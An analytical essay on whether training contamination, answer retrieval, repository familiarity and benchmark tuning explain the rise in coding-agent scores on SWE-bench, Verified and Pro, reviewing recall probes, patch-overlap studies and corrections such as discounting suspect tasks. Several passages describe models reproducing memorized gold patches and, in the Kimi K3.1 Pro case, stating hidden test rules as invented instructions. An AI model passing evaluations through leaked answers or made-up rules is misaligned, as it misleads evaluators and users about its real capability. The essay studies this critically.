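# Do Contamination and Benchmark Overfitting Explain the Rising Scores of AI Agents?

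## How coding agents are scored, and what could inflate a score

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. The harness is the software that runs the model, supplies its tools and records the result. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can grade. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of tasks an agent solves when it gets one attempt at each.

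The best-known benchmark for coding agents is SWE-bench, which appeared in October 2023 and has two main successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate in this family rose from about 2% in 2023 to above 80% by 2026. Most of the answers to these tasks are on the public internet, and some researchers suspect that part of the rise comes from models having seen them, or from developers tailoring their systems to a test they already knew, rather than from agents getting better at fixing software.

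### From a bug report to a graded task

Much of the world's open-source code is on GitHub, a website that stores each project as a repository. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature writes an issue. Another programmer answers with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that the project's maintainers can merge. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from these records. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each change. After they removed candidates that would not install or run, and those in which no test went from failing to passing, 2,294 tasks remained.

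For each task, the system being tested receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository as it stood before the fix. Issues average 195 words and repositories average 438,000 lines, so the system has to search through a lot of irrelevant code. It returns a patch, which is a list of changed lines. The human programmer's original patch, called the gold patch, averages 33 lines across 1.7 files.

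The harness applies the system's patch and runs tests that the system is not meant to see. It does not compare the patch with the human fix. Some of the tests failed before the human fix and must now pass. Others (a median of 51 per task) passed before the fix and must still pass, which guards against a patch that breaks something else. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unsolved.

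OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The hidden test calls `kernS` on that expression and checks the value, so any edit that fixes the crash and returns the right value passes, whether or not it resembles the gold patch. Hidden tests also catch subtler mistakes. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such tasks found the right function but rewrote it as if a certain setting were always on. A hidden test with the setting off exposed the error.

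Building tasks this way takes little effort, because a programmer has already done the work and written the tests. But the issue, the gold patch and the hidden tests were all public before the benchmark existed. To address this, Jimenez and colleagues suggested continually adding issues newer than a model's training data. A task is fresh in this sense if it appeared after the developer collected the tested model's training data, and private if nobody has published its text, solution or tests.

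### Verified and Pro

Some tasks in the original set were close to impossible because the issue gave too little detail or the tests were too strict. In August 2024, OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to release Verified, which was meant to exclude these tasks. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the original tasks. Three reviewers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how unfair the tests were, and OpenAI dropped the task if any of them gave a rating of 2 or more. This rule, together with other serious flaws that reviewers flagged, removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks. From the remainder, OpenAI kept as many of the long tasks as it could and chose the rest at random, for a total of 500.

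Most of the tasks are short. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500, and more than an hour for only 45. The review did not address whether models had already seen the tasks, and OpenAI warned in the same post that models trained on internet text probably had.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to deal with exposure directly. Their benchmark, a product of the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three parts:

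- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories. Developers usually quote their Pro scores on this set.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale has not published the tasks, though the underlying code is public.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 codebases that Scale acquired from start-ups. These are private tasks in the full sense.

The open-source repositories all carry copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues reason that this deters companies from training on the code. It may, but the deterrent is only legal, and any crawler can still fetch the code and its fixes from the web.

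Pro's tasks are also bigger. The team worked from pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of a project) and discarded trivial edits, so the gold patches average 107 lines across 4.1 files. By their count, 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines. Commit messages often explain very little, so human writers supplied a problem statement, a list of requirements based on the tests and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests would call. When Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5 the problem statement alone, its pass rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Information about what the tests expect can therefore account for more than half of a score, and Pro openly gives some of it to every agent.

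### The scores since 2023

The series starts in October 2023, when Claude 2, an Anthropic model, solved 1.96% of the original tasks. A keyword search picked some files, and the model wrote a patch from them without running anything, so it was not working as an agent. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the gold patch had edited, it still solved only 4.8%. By early August 2024 the best agents had reached 20% on the original set, and later that month OpenAI reported 33.2% on Verified for its model GPT-4o.

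OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the 80.9%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here*. The latest figure is 97.0%, which Claude Opus 5 held on September 1, 2026 on *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from Vals AI, which runs its own evaluations. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on Verified because scores have almost no room left to rise.

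Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose faster. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The first score is GPT-5's. The second comes from Anthropic's announcements of June 2026, and sources disagree about which model achieved it. A table in R&D World (2026), compiled from Anthropic's technical documents, lists 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 80.0% for Claude Fable 5, whereas The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* attributes the 80.3% to Fable 5. The discrepancy matters little because the two share a base model. Morph's vendor page *SWE-bench Pro* lists a later result of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in a collection of scores reported by the models' developers.

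These points come from different tests taken under different conditions, so the slope of a line through them may not reflect real progress alone. Conditions can change a score considerably. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, ran the same models under two harnesses in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* and found gaps of up to 25 percentage points. Other sources also compare results for the same model when something around it changes.

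| Model | What changed | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | From an early retrieval harness to the agent CodeR, on an easier 300-task subset of SWE-bench | 2.7% | 28.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | From the original task set to Verified | 16% | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | From a $2 cost limit and 50 turns to looser limits, on Pro | 25.9% | 41.8% | Deng and colleagues |
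| GPT-5.4 mini | From a plain command-line harness to OpenAI's Codex, on Pro | 38.3% | 50.7% | CAIS |

The model had no further training between the two runs in any of these rows, so neither greater skill nor extra exposure in training can explain the difference. A richer harness could still give an agent more chances to look an answer up. About half of GPT-4o's 33.2% came from the switch to Verified. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that Verified mostly dropped impossible tasks rather than simply favouring easy ones. On Pro, the well-known starting point of 23.3% was GPT-5's score at medium reasoning effort under the tight limits. With high effort and looser limits, the same model scored 41.8% on the same tasks. Measured from that score, the rise to 80.3% is about 38 points instead of 57.

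Measurement conditions also changed later. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a research institute's tracker, reports that a February 2026 upgrade to its harness, test environments and token limits significantly raised scores by itself. The official SWE-bench leaderboard mixes simple agents with systems that make several attempts and review them, so its maintainers keep a separate comparison in which every model gets only a command line.

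Scores still rise a lot when models are tested under the same conditions. Vals AI ran nearly all its models with the same minimal harness, under which GPT-5 scored 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 76.4% and Claude Opus 5 97.0%. Much of that gain came on harder tasks. On the 42 tasks that human reviewers had estimated would take one to four hours, GPT-5 solved 26% and Claude Opus 5 solved 90%.

Developers' own scores are also reasonably close to the results outsiders got when they repeated the test. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported 51.6% on Pro, CAIS measured 51.4%, and the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists 45.9%. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 53.4%, CAIS measured 56.7%, and Scale lists 51.9%. Scale's highest score is 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, but its leaderboard includes neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5, so the gap between 61.5% and 80.3% doesn't measure exaggeration.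 These checks can't detect exposure, because a model that has memorized an answer will also reproduce it for an independent tester.

### The sceptical argument

To conclude that leaked information explains the rise, a sceptic needs three premises:

1. Agents had the answers to benchmark tasks, or information specific to the tests.
2. Having that information raised their scores.
3. The effect grew over time, by enough to account for the rise.

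People who worry about contamination tend to focus on showing that models saw the answers. To explain rising scores, they also need to show that the advantage this gives has grown. An unfair advantage that stayed the same from 2023 to 2026 would have inflated scores in both years, so it would not explain why the later scores are higher.

OpenAI, which has since withdrawn its support for both Verified and Pro, made the clearest case that contamination inflates scores in February 2026. It argued that leading models had seen some of the tasks and fixes in training, and were more likely to pass those tasks because they knew details that the issue left out. It concluded that gains on Verified "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark at training time". Scale Labs claims more modestly that models have likely seen the code in older benchmarks, so outsiders have trouble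 telling whether a model solved a problem or remembered the solution.

OpenAI's claim is narrow. It concerns a period in which the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, a difference of 30 tasks out of 500, and in the same post OpenAI credits Verified with providing a strong signal of progress after its release. Neither OpenAI nor Scale has asserted anything close to the broader claim that leaked answers account for most of the climb from 2%.

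Others have rejected or set aside this worry. Jimenez and colleagues tested it in 2023 by splitting their tasks by date. If models were reproducing later versions of the code, they should have done worse on pull requests from 2023 onwards, which they were less likely to have seen. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, and most other models showed similarly small differences in either direction. GPT-4 was the exception, solving 1.96% of the older tasks and none of the newer ones, but it was tested on only a quarter of the tasks. The team called the result "largely promising" and judged that models were unlikely to cheat by generating a newer version of the repository. That was a fair reading at the time, but the models it tested solved almost nothing, so the result tells us little about models that solve nearly everything. CAIS, writing when scores were much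 higher, treats Pro as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability than Verified and uses it to track progress.

### Four ways to inflate a score

Inflation here means the difference between a reported pass rate and the rate the agent would reach without leaked or test-specific information. It has four possible sources:

- Training contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks, solutions or hidden tests in a model's training data.
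- Repository familiarity is knowledge of a code base's names and layout that a model gained in training, without memory of the particular fix.
- Answer retrieval, which some researchers call runtime contamination, happens when an agent finds the published solution while the test is running.
- Benchmark tuning is the optimization of a model or harness for a particular benchmark without training on its test items.

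Familiarity with a repository is hard to classify as cheating, because experienced maintainers have it too. It still matters if the goal is to predict how an agent will perform on unfamiliar code.

Faulty tests can push a score either way. Overly strict tests lower it by rejecting correct solutions that lack details missing from the task description, while low-coverage tests raise it by accepting incomplete or wrong solutions. Strict tests also increase the advantage an agent gets from a leak. If the hidden tests require a function name that appears nowhere in the issue, an agent that remembers the gold patch can supply the name, while any other agent has to guess it.

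In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) combines these concerns into three conditions. A pass is evidence of capability only if the tasks resemble the work one cares about, the solution does not depend on exposure before or during the task, and the grading rejects wrong answers. Each condition supports a different inference, so a benchmark with excellent tests can still be useless as evidence if its answers have leaked.

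### How much exposure would the rise require?

A little arithmetic helps to separate a distorted score from a distorted trend. Let c be the share of tasks whose answer reaches the agent, by whatever route. Let p be the agent's unaided pass rate, and q its pass rate when the answer is available. The reported score S is then

S = (1 − c)p + cq

and the inflation is the difference between S and p:

S − p = c(q − p)

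Leaked answers therefore inflate a score less as the agent improves, because they only help on tasks the agent would otherwise fail.

Suppose an agent sees the answers to a fifth of the tasks and passes 95% of those. If it passes 30% of the remaining tasks, it will score 43% overall. That score could rise to 75% because the agent sees the answers to more tasks, or because it gets better at solving tasks without them.

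| | c | p | q | S | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Skill rises, exposure constant | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Exposure rises, skill constant | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

If greater skill explains the rise, the unaided rate has gone from 30% to 70%, a gain of 40 points, while the score has gained only 32. Constant exposure therefore overstates the agent's ability in both years and understates its progress. If greater exposure explains the rise, the share of tasks with a leaked answer has to grow from 20% to about 69%. A sceptic can accept the first row of the table as proof of contamination, but needs something like the last row to attribute the rise to it.

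Models might also get better at using answers they had already seen, which would raise q while c stayed the same. Scores could then rise somewhat without any new leak, but a change in q can never add more than c to the score. If a fifth of the tasks were exposed, the increase would be at most 20 points.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much leakage the real scores would require. If unaided ability has stayed at GPT-4o's 33.2% on Verified since August 2024, and agents solve every task whose answer they have, reaching 80.9% would require leaked answers on about 71% of the tasks, and reaching 97.0% would require about 96%. The second assumption favours the sceptic. These shares would be higher if GPT-4o's own score was already inflated. On Pro, starting from GPT-5's 41.8% under the looser limits, a score of 80.3% would require leaked answers on about 66% of the tasks.

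Milder versions of the argument, in which only some of the tasks leaked, have trouble explaining scores this high. If half of Verified had leaked and Claude Opus 5 had solved all of that half from memory, it would still have had to solve 94% of the other half to reach 97.0%.

All of this assumes that the exposed tasks are as hard as the rest, and the last calculation depends heavily on that assumption. If p′ is the agent's unaided pass rate on the exposed tasks alone, the inflation is c(q − p′). If the leaked half consists of easy tasks that the agent would have solved anyway, inflation is close to zero. If it consists of tasks the agent could never have solved by itself, the true rate is 47% rather than 97.0%, even though the agent solved 94% of the other tasks unaided. Estimating the inflation therefore requires some measure of how the agent would have done unaided on the contaminated tasks,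 as well as a count of them.

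## Training on the answers

The fixes in SWE-bench were public before the benchmark existed, so models have almost certainly trained on some of them. It is much harder to find out how many tasks this affects, and harder still to show that an agent passed a task because it remembered the answer.

### How fixes reach training data

Benchmark answers get into training data mainly through the code itself. Developers train models on open-source repositories, and once a project's maintainers merge a fix, every later copy of the project contains it. Training on a recent copy of Django, a Python framework for building websites, therefore exposes a model to the corrected versions of files that SWE-bench gives agents in an older, broken state. The pull requests containing the fixes and the release notes announcing them are also public. The benchmark is also online, with each issue next to its gold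 patch and hidden tests, and people copy it and write about it.

How much of an answer a model can learn depends on the source. A later copy of the repository contains the finished code but doesn't mark which lines fixed which bug, while a copy of the benchmark contains the whole answer. Release notes may reveal only a name, which is sometimes enough, even though the model still has to write the feature. OpenAI describes a Django task whose hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" (versions of Django), then implemented it.

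A model can be exposed to benchmark tasks during pre-training, when it learns from an enormous collection of text, or during post-training, when developers often let it attempt tasks and reward the successful attempts. If benchmark tasks are included in post-training, the model could learn what the hidden tests require without ever reading them, because it is rewarded for solutions that pass.

OpenAI recommends that benchmark publishers password-protect their files, and that developers filter out any document containing a canary string, a unique marker that benchmark authors insert for this purpose. Both measures help against copies of the benchmark, but neither removes the fix from the repository it came from.

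### How researchers look for exposure

The most direct check is to search the training data for text from the benchmark, which usually only the developer can do. A search for exact matches misses paraphrases and reworked code, and it flags harmless passages, such as a copy of the issue without the fix. Outsiders sometimes measure how well a model predicts the test text instead. But a model can predict conventional code well even if it has never seen it, and *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) points out that the method needs token probabilities, which most commercial models don't expose.

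A recall probe tests whether a model can reproduce the fix without being given the repository. If the model reproduces it accurately from the task number alone, that is hard to explain unless it saw the fix in training. Failure doesn't rule out exposure, because a different prompt might have worked. False positives occur when the prompt reveals enough for a competent programmer to guess the rest.

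The third method compares the patch an agent wrote during the test with the gold patch. It examines what the agent actually did, but it misses an agent that remembers the idea of a fix and writes it in different code, or remembers only a name like `edit_only`. It also flags fixes that have only one natural form and fixes that the issue spells out, because an agent that copies a fix from the issue will match the gold patch without any training exposure. Issues that spell out the fix may be common. Song cites a manual review by Aleithan and colleagues (2024), who found the solution in the issue text or comments for 32.67% of successful patches.

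### Reciting answers on request

In February 2026, OpenAI published a test of what three models could recall about Verified tasks: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, gold patch and tests, and had it question the three models for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply and write the opening words of the target model's answer. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked too much of the answer, and people reviewed the transcripts that OpenAI published.

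OpenAI printed one example of exposure per model, and the three differ a lot in what they establish.

Gemini's response is the clearest example. GPT-5 gave Gemini only a task number and asked for the task text and the patch. Gemini returned a summary of the bug (usernames could end in an invisible line break) and a patch that matched the gold patch, including the line numbers.

GPT-5.2 was given a task number and part of the description, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It answered with a patch that returns early if the username or the password is missing. The text it was given doesn't mention passwords, so that detail probably came from memory. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 labelled its version approximate and put the new lines in the wrong place. The gold patch checks for a missing username after Django has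 looked for it under an alternative field name. GPT-5.2's version checks before that, so it would wrongly reject a login if the site's code passes the username only under the alternative name, such as `email`.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines from Astropy, an astronomy library, along with the comment above them. The gold patch deletes these lines and adds nothing, and GPT-5's question had already revealed that the fix was to stop a certain automatic conversion. So Opus had memorized the file as it stood before the fix, which every agent can read when it attempts the task. In the previous section's terms, this looks more like repository familiarity than knowledge of the answer.

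The post gives no rate for the benchmark as a whole, so readers cannot derive the share of exposed tasks from it. Even a count of successful recitations would not show how often agents draw on memorized answers, because fifteen turns of questioning by a model that holds the answer can extract things that would never come up while an agent was fixing a bug. OpenAI also reports no results for tasks too new for the models to have seen, which would have shown how often the procedure raises a false alarm. The closest comparison is SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

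*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) used a test of recall that leaves less room for guessing. The researchers gave four base models, which have only been pre-trained, a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after it answered. Base models continue in the same format, and some of these wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. After one programming problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, reproducing a typo ("examble") from the original.

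Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of the items in HumanEval (short programming problems) in full, along with 85.4% of those in OpenBookQA (a science quiz) and 80.1% of those in GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, and the other two models, from DeepSeek and Tencent, reproduced 9.1% and 6.7%.

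Even this test can overstate or understate exposure. All four models appeared to leak 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a benchmark built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, because a model that has seen one sentence of a pair can infer the other. ERNIE's figure fell from 96.3% on HumanEval to 6.1% on HumanEval+, an extension of the same benchmark, so an exact-match rule can miss a lot of exposure when the reference text differs slightly. These benchmarks consist of short questions rather than agent tasks, so the results are not direct evidence about SWE-bench. They do show that whole test sets get into pre-training data, and that the extent varies enormously between developers.

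### Copying during the task

Recall probes can't show whether agents rely on memory when fixing a bug in a repository, so researchers have compared the agents' code with the published code.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely agents' patches match the reference solutions in a benchmark of 284 tasks built by Scale AI. In 70 of the tasks the agent has to refactor code, which means reorganizing it without changing what it does, and in 90 it has to write tests. The instructions are new, but the reference solutions for the refactoring tasks come from public pull requests. The overlap score, measured only for attempts that passed, is the number of added lines that the agent's patch and the reference solution share, divided by the number of distinct added lines in either, so an exact copy would score 1.

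On refactoring, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test writing, it was between 0.08 and 0.11 for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that agents were writing their own code rather than reproducing the original. That seems right for test writing, but the refactoring averages are harder to interpret. Refactoring mostly involves moving existing lines, and most of the tasks prescribe an interface, so even programmers working independently would produce overlapping code. A minority of the patches could also be copies. If a fifth of Opus 4.6's passing patches had been identical to the gold patch and the rest had averaged 0.39, the overall average would still have been 0.51.

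In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) at Meta found much heavier copying on a different kind of task. Agents had to build a complete program from a written specification, starting in an empty folder with no internet access. Each of the 186 tasks is based on a public repository, but the specification and the hidden tests are new. The team cut the agent's code into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens (small units of text) and calculated the share that also occurs in the original repository, which they call containment.

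Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% containment on 30 tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 25 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24, and each had at least one task above 97%. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exceeded 50% on four tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 on two. The highest values for the other eight models ranged from 11% to 33%.

Those eight models show roughly how much overlap comes from shared conventions and common idioms, so this is better evidence than the SWE Atlas averages. If an agent starts with an empty folder and no internet access, and 98% of the 12-token sequences in its code match a particular repository, it has almost certainly memorised that repository. The behaviour also seems to be new, since Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same line, had no task with more than 34% overlap.

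Song tried to detect memory from a single model's behaviour, without relying on the gold patch alone. The idea is to have the model solve the same task several times in separate sessions. A model that remembers the fix should write the same patch every time, whereas one that is working it out should vary. Song combined three measurements into a contamination score:

score = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − s)

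g is the average similarity of the attempts to the gold patch, s is the spread of those similarities, and d is how much the attempts differ from one another. A score of 0.6 or more counts as a sign of contamination.

Song ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of nine Verified tasks, giving it the issue text but no repository. On two Django tasks, it wrote the same patch all five times, in about five seconds and without any analysis. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had reproduced these same tasks from memory in OpenAI's tests. Claude's patches for them scored 1.00 and 0.96. On six other tasks, it reasoned first, took 17 to 21 seconds and wrote varied patches, which scored between 0.37 and 0.53.

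The ninth task scored 0.64, although its patches barely resembled the gold patch. Song attributes this to the model having memorized a different solution. But up to half a point comes from consistency alone, so any fix that is obvious to a model will score well. One of the two Django tasks has the same problem, because the issue, as Gemini recited it, gives the corrected expression. A model that follows the issue would write nearly the same patch every time.

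Song reports a perfect separation between contaminated and uncontaminated tasks (p ≈ 0.012), but that result depends on sorting the tasks after the experiment. Song had initially listed three tasks as suspected of contamination, including the Astropy task that Opus 4.5 recited for OpenAI. Opus 4.6 wrote five different patches for that task and scored 0.51, lower than its scores on two of the tasks that were not on the list. Song then moved the Astropy task to the uncontaminated group, moved the task that scored 0.64 to the contaminated group, and calculated the separation from the new groups. The study covers only nine tasks and one model, so it is better read as a demonstration of a method than as an estimate.

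The Astropy result is still useful. Opus 4.5 could quote the old file, and its successor wrote a different wrong patch each time. This is what one would expect if Opus 4.5 had memorized the file but not the fix, though it isn't proof, because the two are different models.

### From recall to a pass

The sceptic's second premise was that having the answers raised the agents' scores. OpenAI asserts this, but its post does not give separate pass rates for exposed and unexposed tasks. Its evidence is a set of nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, including the one that required the name `edit_only`. Recall probably decided the result there, since an agent that did not know the name would have had to guess it. On an ordinary task, where the issue describes the bug adequately, an agent might remember the fix but also be able to find it unaided, in which case remembering it would not raise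 the score.

Comparing pass rates won't separate these cases. Short fixes are easier both to remember and to write, so agents would pass memorized tasks more often even if memory made no difference. In Song's data, an extreme example, Opus 4.6 passed all ten attempts on the two Django tasks and none of the 35 attempts on the other seven. But Song had chosen most of the seven because they had flawed tests or low solve rates.

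Ding and colleagues compared pass rates on tasks above and below 50% containment. The last column of this table shows the difference multiplied by the share of tasks above 50%, which is the effect on the overall score if copying was the only reason for the difference.

| Model | Pass rate | Tasks above 50% containment | Difference in pass rate on those tasks | Implied effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
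| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 30 of 186 | −0.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 25 of 186 | +9.6 points | +1.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 24 of 186 | +5.3 points | +0.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 0 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 0 | | |

With so few tasks above the line, differences of about 10 points in either direction could easily be due to chance. None of the three differences is clearly distinguishable from zero.

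The models might have relied on memory mainly for tasks they would otherwise have failed, in which case similar pass rates would hide a real benefit. But even if Opus 5 passed all 25 of its high-overlap tasks and would have failed every one without its memory of the code, that would account for only 13 of the 45 points by which its score exceeded Opus 4.6's. The other 32 points must have some other explanation, part of which is the higher reasoning setting that Opus 5 ran on. GPT-5.6 Sol also reached 61.2% without exceeding 15% containment on any task, so a high score on this benchmark does not require copying.

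These results don't transfer directly to SWE-bench. The E2E-SWE team wrote new specifications and tests, so remembered code may not pass them. In SWE-bench, the hidden tests came from the same pull request as the gold patch, and an agent that reproduces the patch will pass them. I expect recall to help more there, on tasks where the agent remembers the patch.

An agent that mentions a requirement found only in a benchmark's hidden tests may be recalling it from training. Qin and colleagues looked for such requirements on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by having Kimi K3.1 Pro and its predecessor, Kimi K3, attempt 63 tasks once each. A judge model then searched each agent's text for requirements that the hidden tests enforce but that appear neither in the instructions nor in anything the agent had read. It found candidates on 9 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 for K3. When the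 researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning to make it list its instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 for K3.

They are candidates because a judge model can't always distinguish recall from a good guess. In one task, the agent has to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though the task doesn't mention them. Harmony textbooks give ranges for the four voices, so some of this could be general knowledge.

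The comparison with K3 makes that explanation less convincing. Moonshot produced K3.1 Pro by training K3 further with reinforcement learning, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Both models therefore had whatever K3 learned about choral music in pre-training, yet K3 produced far fewer of these rules. If the two were equally prone to producing them, a gap of 9 to 1 would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The most likely source is post-training on these tasks or on close copies of them.

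In one case the supposed rule affected the solution. On a task about radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered adding a correction to its formula and had a physical reason to include it, but left it out after writing that its instructions prohibited it. The task contains no such prohibition. The answer passed the hidden test, but the corrected value might have passed too, so the supposed rule may not have made the difference.

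An experiment by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker offers stronger evidence of cause and effect. Qin and colleagues summarize it from a technical report that has not been peer reviewed. Schaeffer and Räuker found that K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules as though they were its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while K3 did so in none. They then edited a task file to contradict one of the rules, and K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. If it had been inferring the rule from the task, its behaviour should have changed after the edit.

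IT之家 lists K3.1 Pro at 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. If the model passed all nine tasks only because of leaked rules, and the 63 tasks are typical of the benchmark, its score without those passes would be about 51%. That would put it below Claude Fable 5.1 (57.9%) and GPT-6 Astra (58.2%), both of which it now beats. The true effect could be smaller, because the model may have failed some of the nine or passed them on merit. It could also be larger, because an agent can follow a remembered rule without writing it down. A distortion of this size would matter a great deal to anyone choosing between models, though most of the score would remain.

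### Discounting the suspect tasks

Evaluators can try to correct for exposure afterwards if it is hard to prevent. Qin and colleagues propose an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every leaked item as wrong without changing the total number of items. This lowers the DeepSeek and Tencent base models' averages over 20 benchmarks by 1.5 and 1.3 points. MiMo drops from 80.0 to 75.0, and ERNIE drops from 85.2 to 68.6, moving from first place among the four to last.

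The Anti-Hack score is deliberately harsh because it counts every leaked item as one the model would have failed on its own. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66 because 158 of the 164 problems leaked. ERNIE solved all six of the others, which make up 3.66% of the test. On GSM8K its score drops from 91.2 to 17.2, but only 19.9% of the items had not leaked, so it got about 86% of those right. If those items are as hard as the rest, and the model really hadn't seen them, leakage inflated its GSM8K score by about 5 points, while the Anti-Hack score subtracts 74.

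Both conditions are doubtful. A model that has memorized 80% of a test has probably seen the other 20% too, and Qin and colleagues warn that failing to detect leakage does not show that the training data were clean. The Anti-Hack score is best read as a lower bound, and the score on the remaining items as an estimate that could be too high.

Anthropic's answer to contamination is of the second kind. Raghavendra and colleagues report that Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of the benchmark for problems that show signs of memorization. Anthropic leaves out the flagged problems and compares its models on the rest. If a new model keeps its lead over an older one on tasks that neither seems to have memorized, leaked answers are unlikely to explain the lead. The margin between the models is more informative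 here than their scores, because the flagged tasks are probably easier than average, so removing them may lower a score even if memorization never helped.

The value of this depends on how many memorized tasks the screen catches. Suppose a share c of the tasks is exposed and the screen catches a share d of those, with no false alarms. Among the tasks that remain, the exposed share is then

c(1 − d) / (1 − cd)

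If half the benchmark's tasks are exposed and the screen removes 80% of those, one in six of the remaining tasks is still exposed. This could inflate the score on the remaining tasks by up to 17 points, the maximum if the agent would have failed every exposed task without the exposure. If the screen removes 95%, about one in twenty of the remaining tasks is exposed.

Anthropic screens its own models and sets its own threshold, and outsiders without the training data have to take the catch rate largely on trust. A threshold that flags only near-copies of the gold patch would miss `edit_only` leaks altogether. The comparison is also fair only if Anthropic drops the tasks that either model has memorized. If it dropped only the tasks the older model had memorized, the newer model would keep any advantage from those it had memorized itself.

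## Familiarity with well-known code repositories

An agent's score can depend on what it knows about the rest of the code, even if it remembers none of the fixes. A maintainer who has worked on Django for ten years may not know how to fix a newly reported bug, but she knows which directory handles database queries and what the main classes do. She will probably find the cause faster than an equally good programmer who is new to the project. An agent whose training data included many copies of Django has a similar advantage, and would keep it even if its developer had filtered every benchmark fix out of that data.

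Whether familiarity with a repository counts as skill depends on what the score is meant to predict. Someone who needs bugs fixed in Django should prefer an agent that knows Django. But scores from famous projects may overstate how well an agent would do on a company's private code that no model has trained on. Epoch AI describes Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a small set of well-known repositories, and questions whether its results carry over to closed-source code.

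### Naming the file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, measured what models know about a repository before they open it. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a repository's name and an issue's text, and asked for the path of one file that would need to change. The models saw no code and no list of files. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file that the gold patch edits. Repositories in SWE-bench Verified have about 760 Python files on average, so a random guess would almost never be correct.

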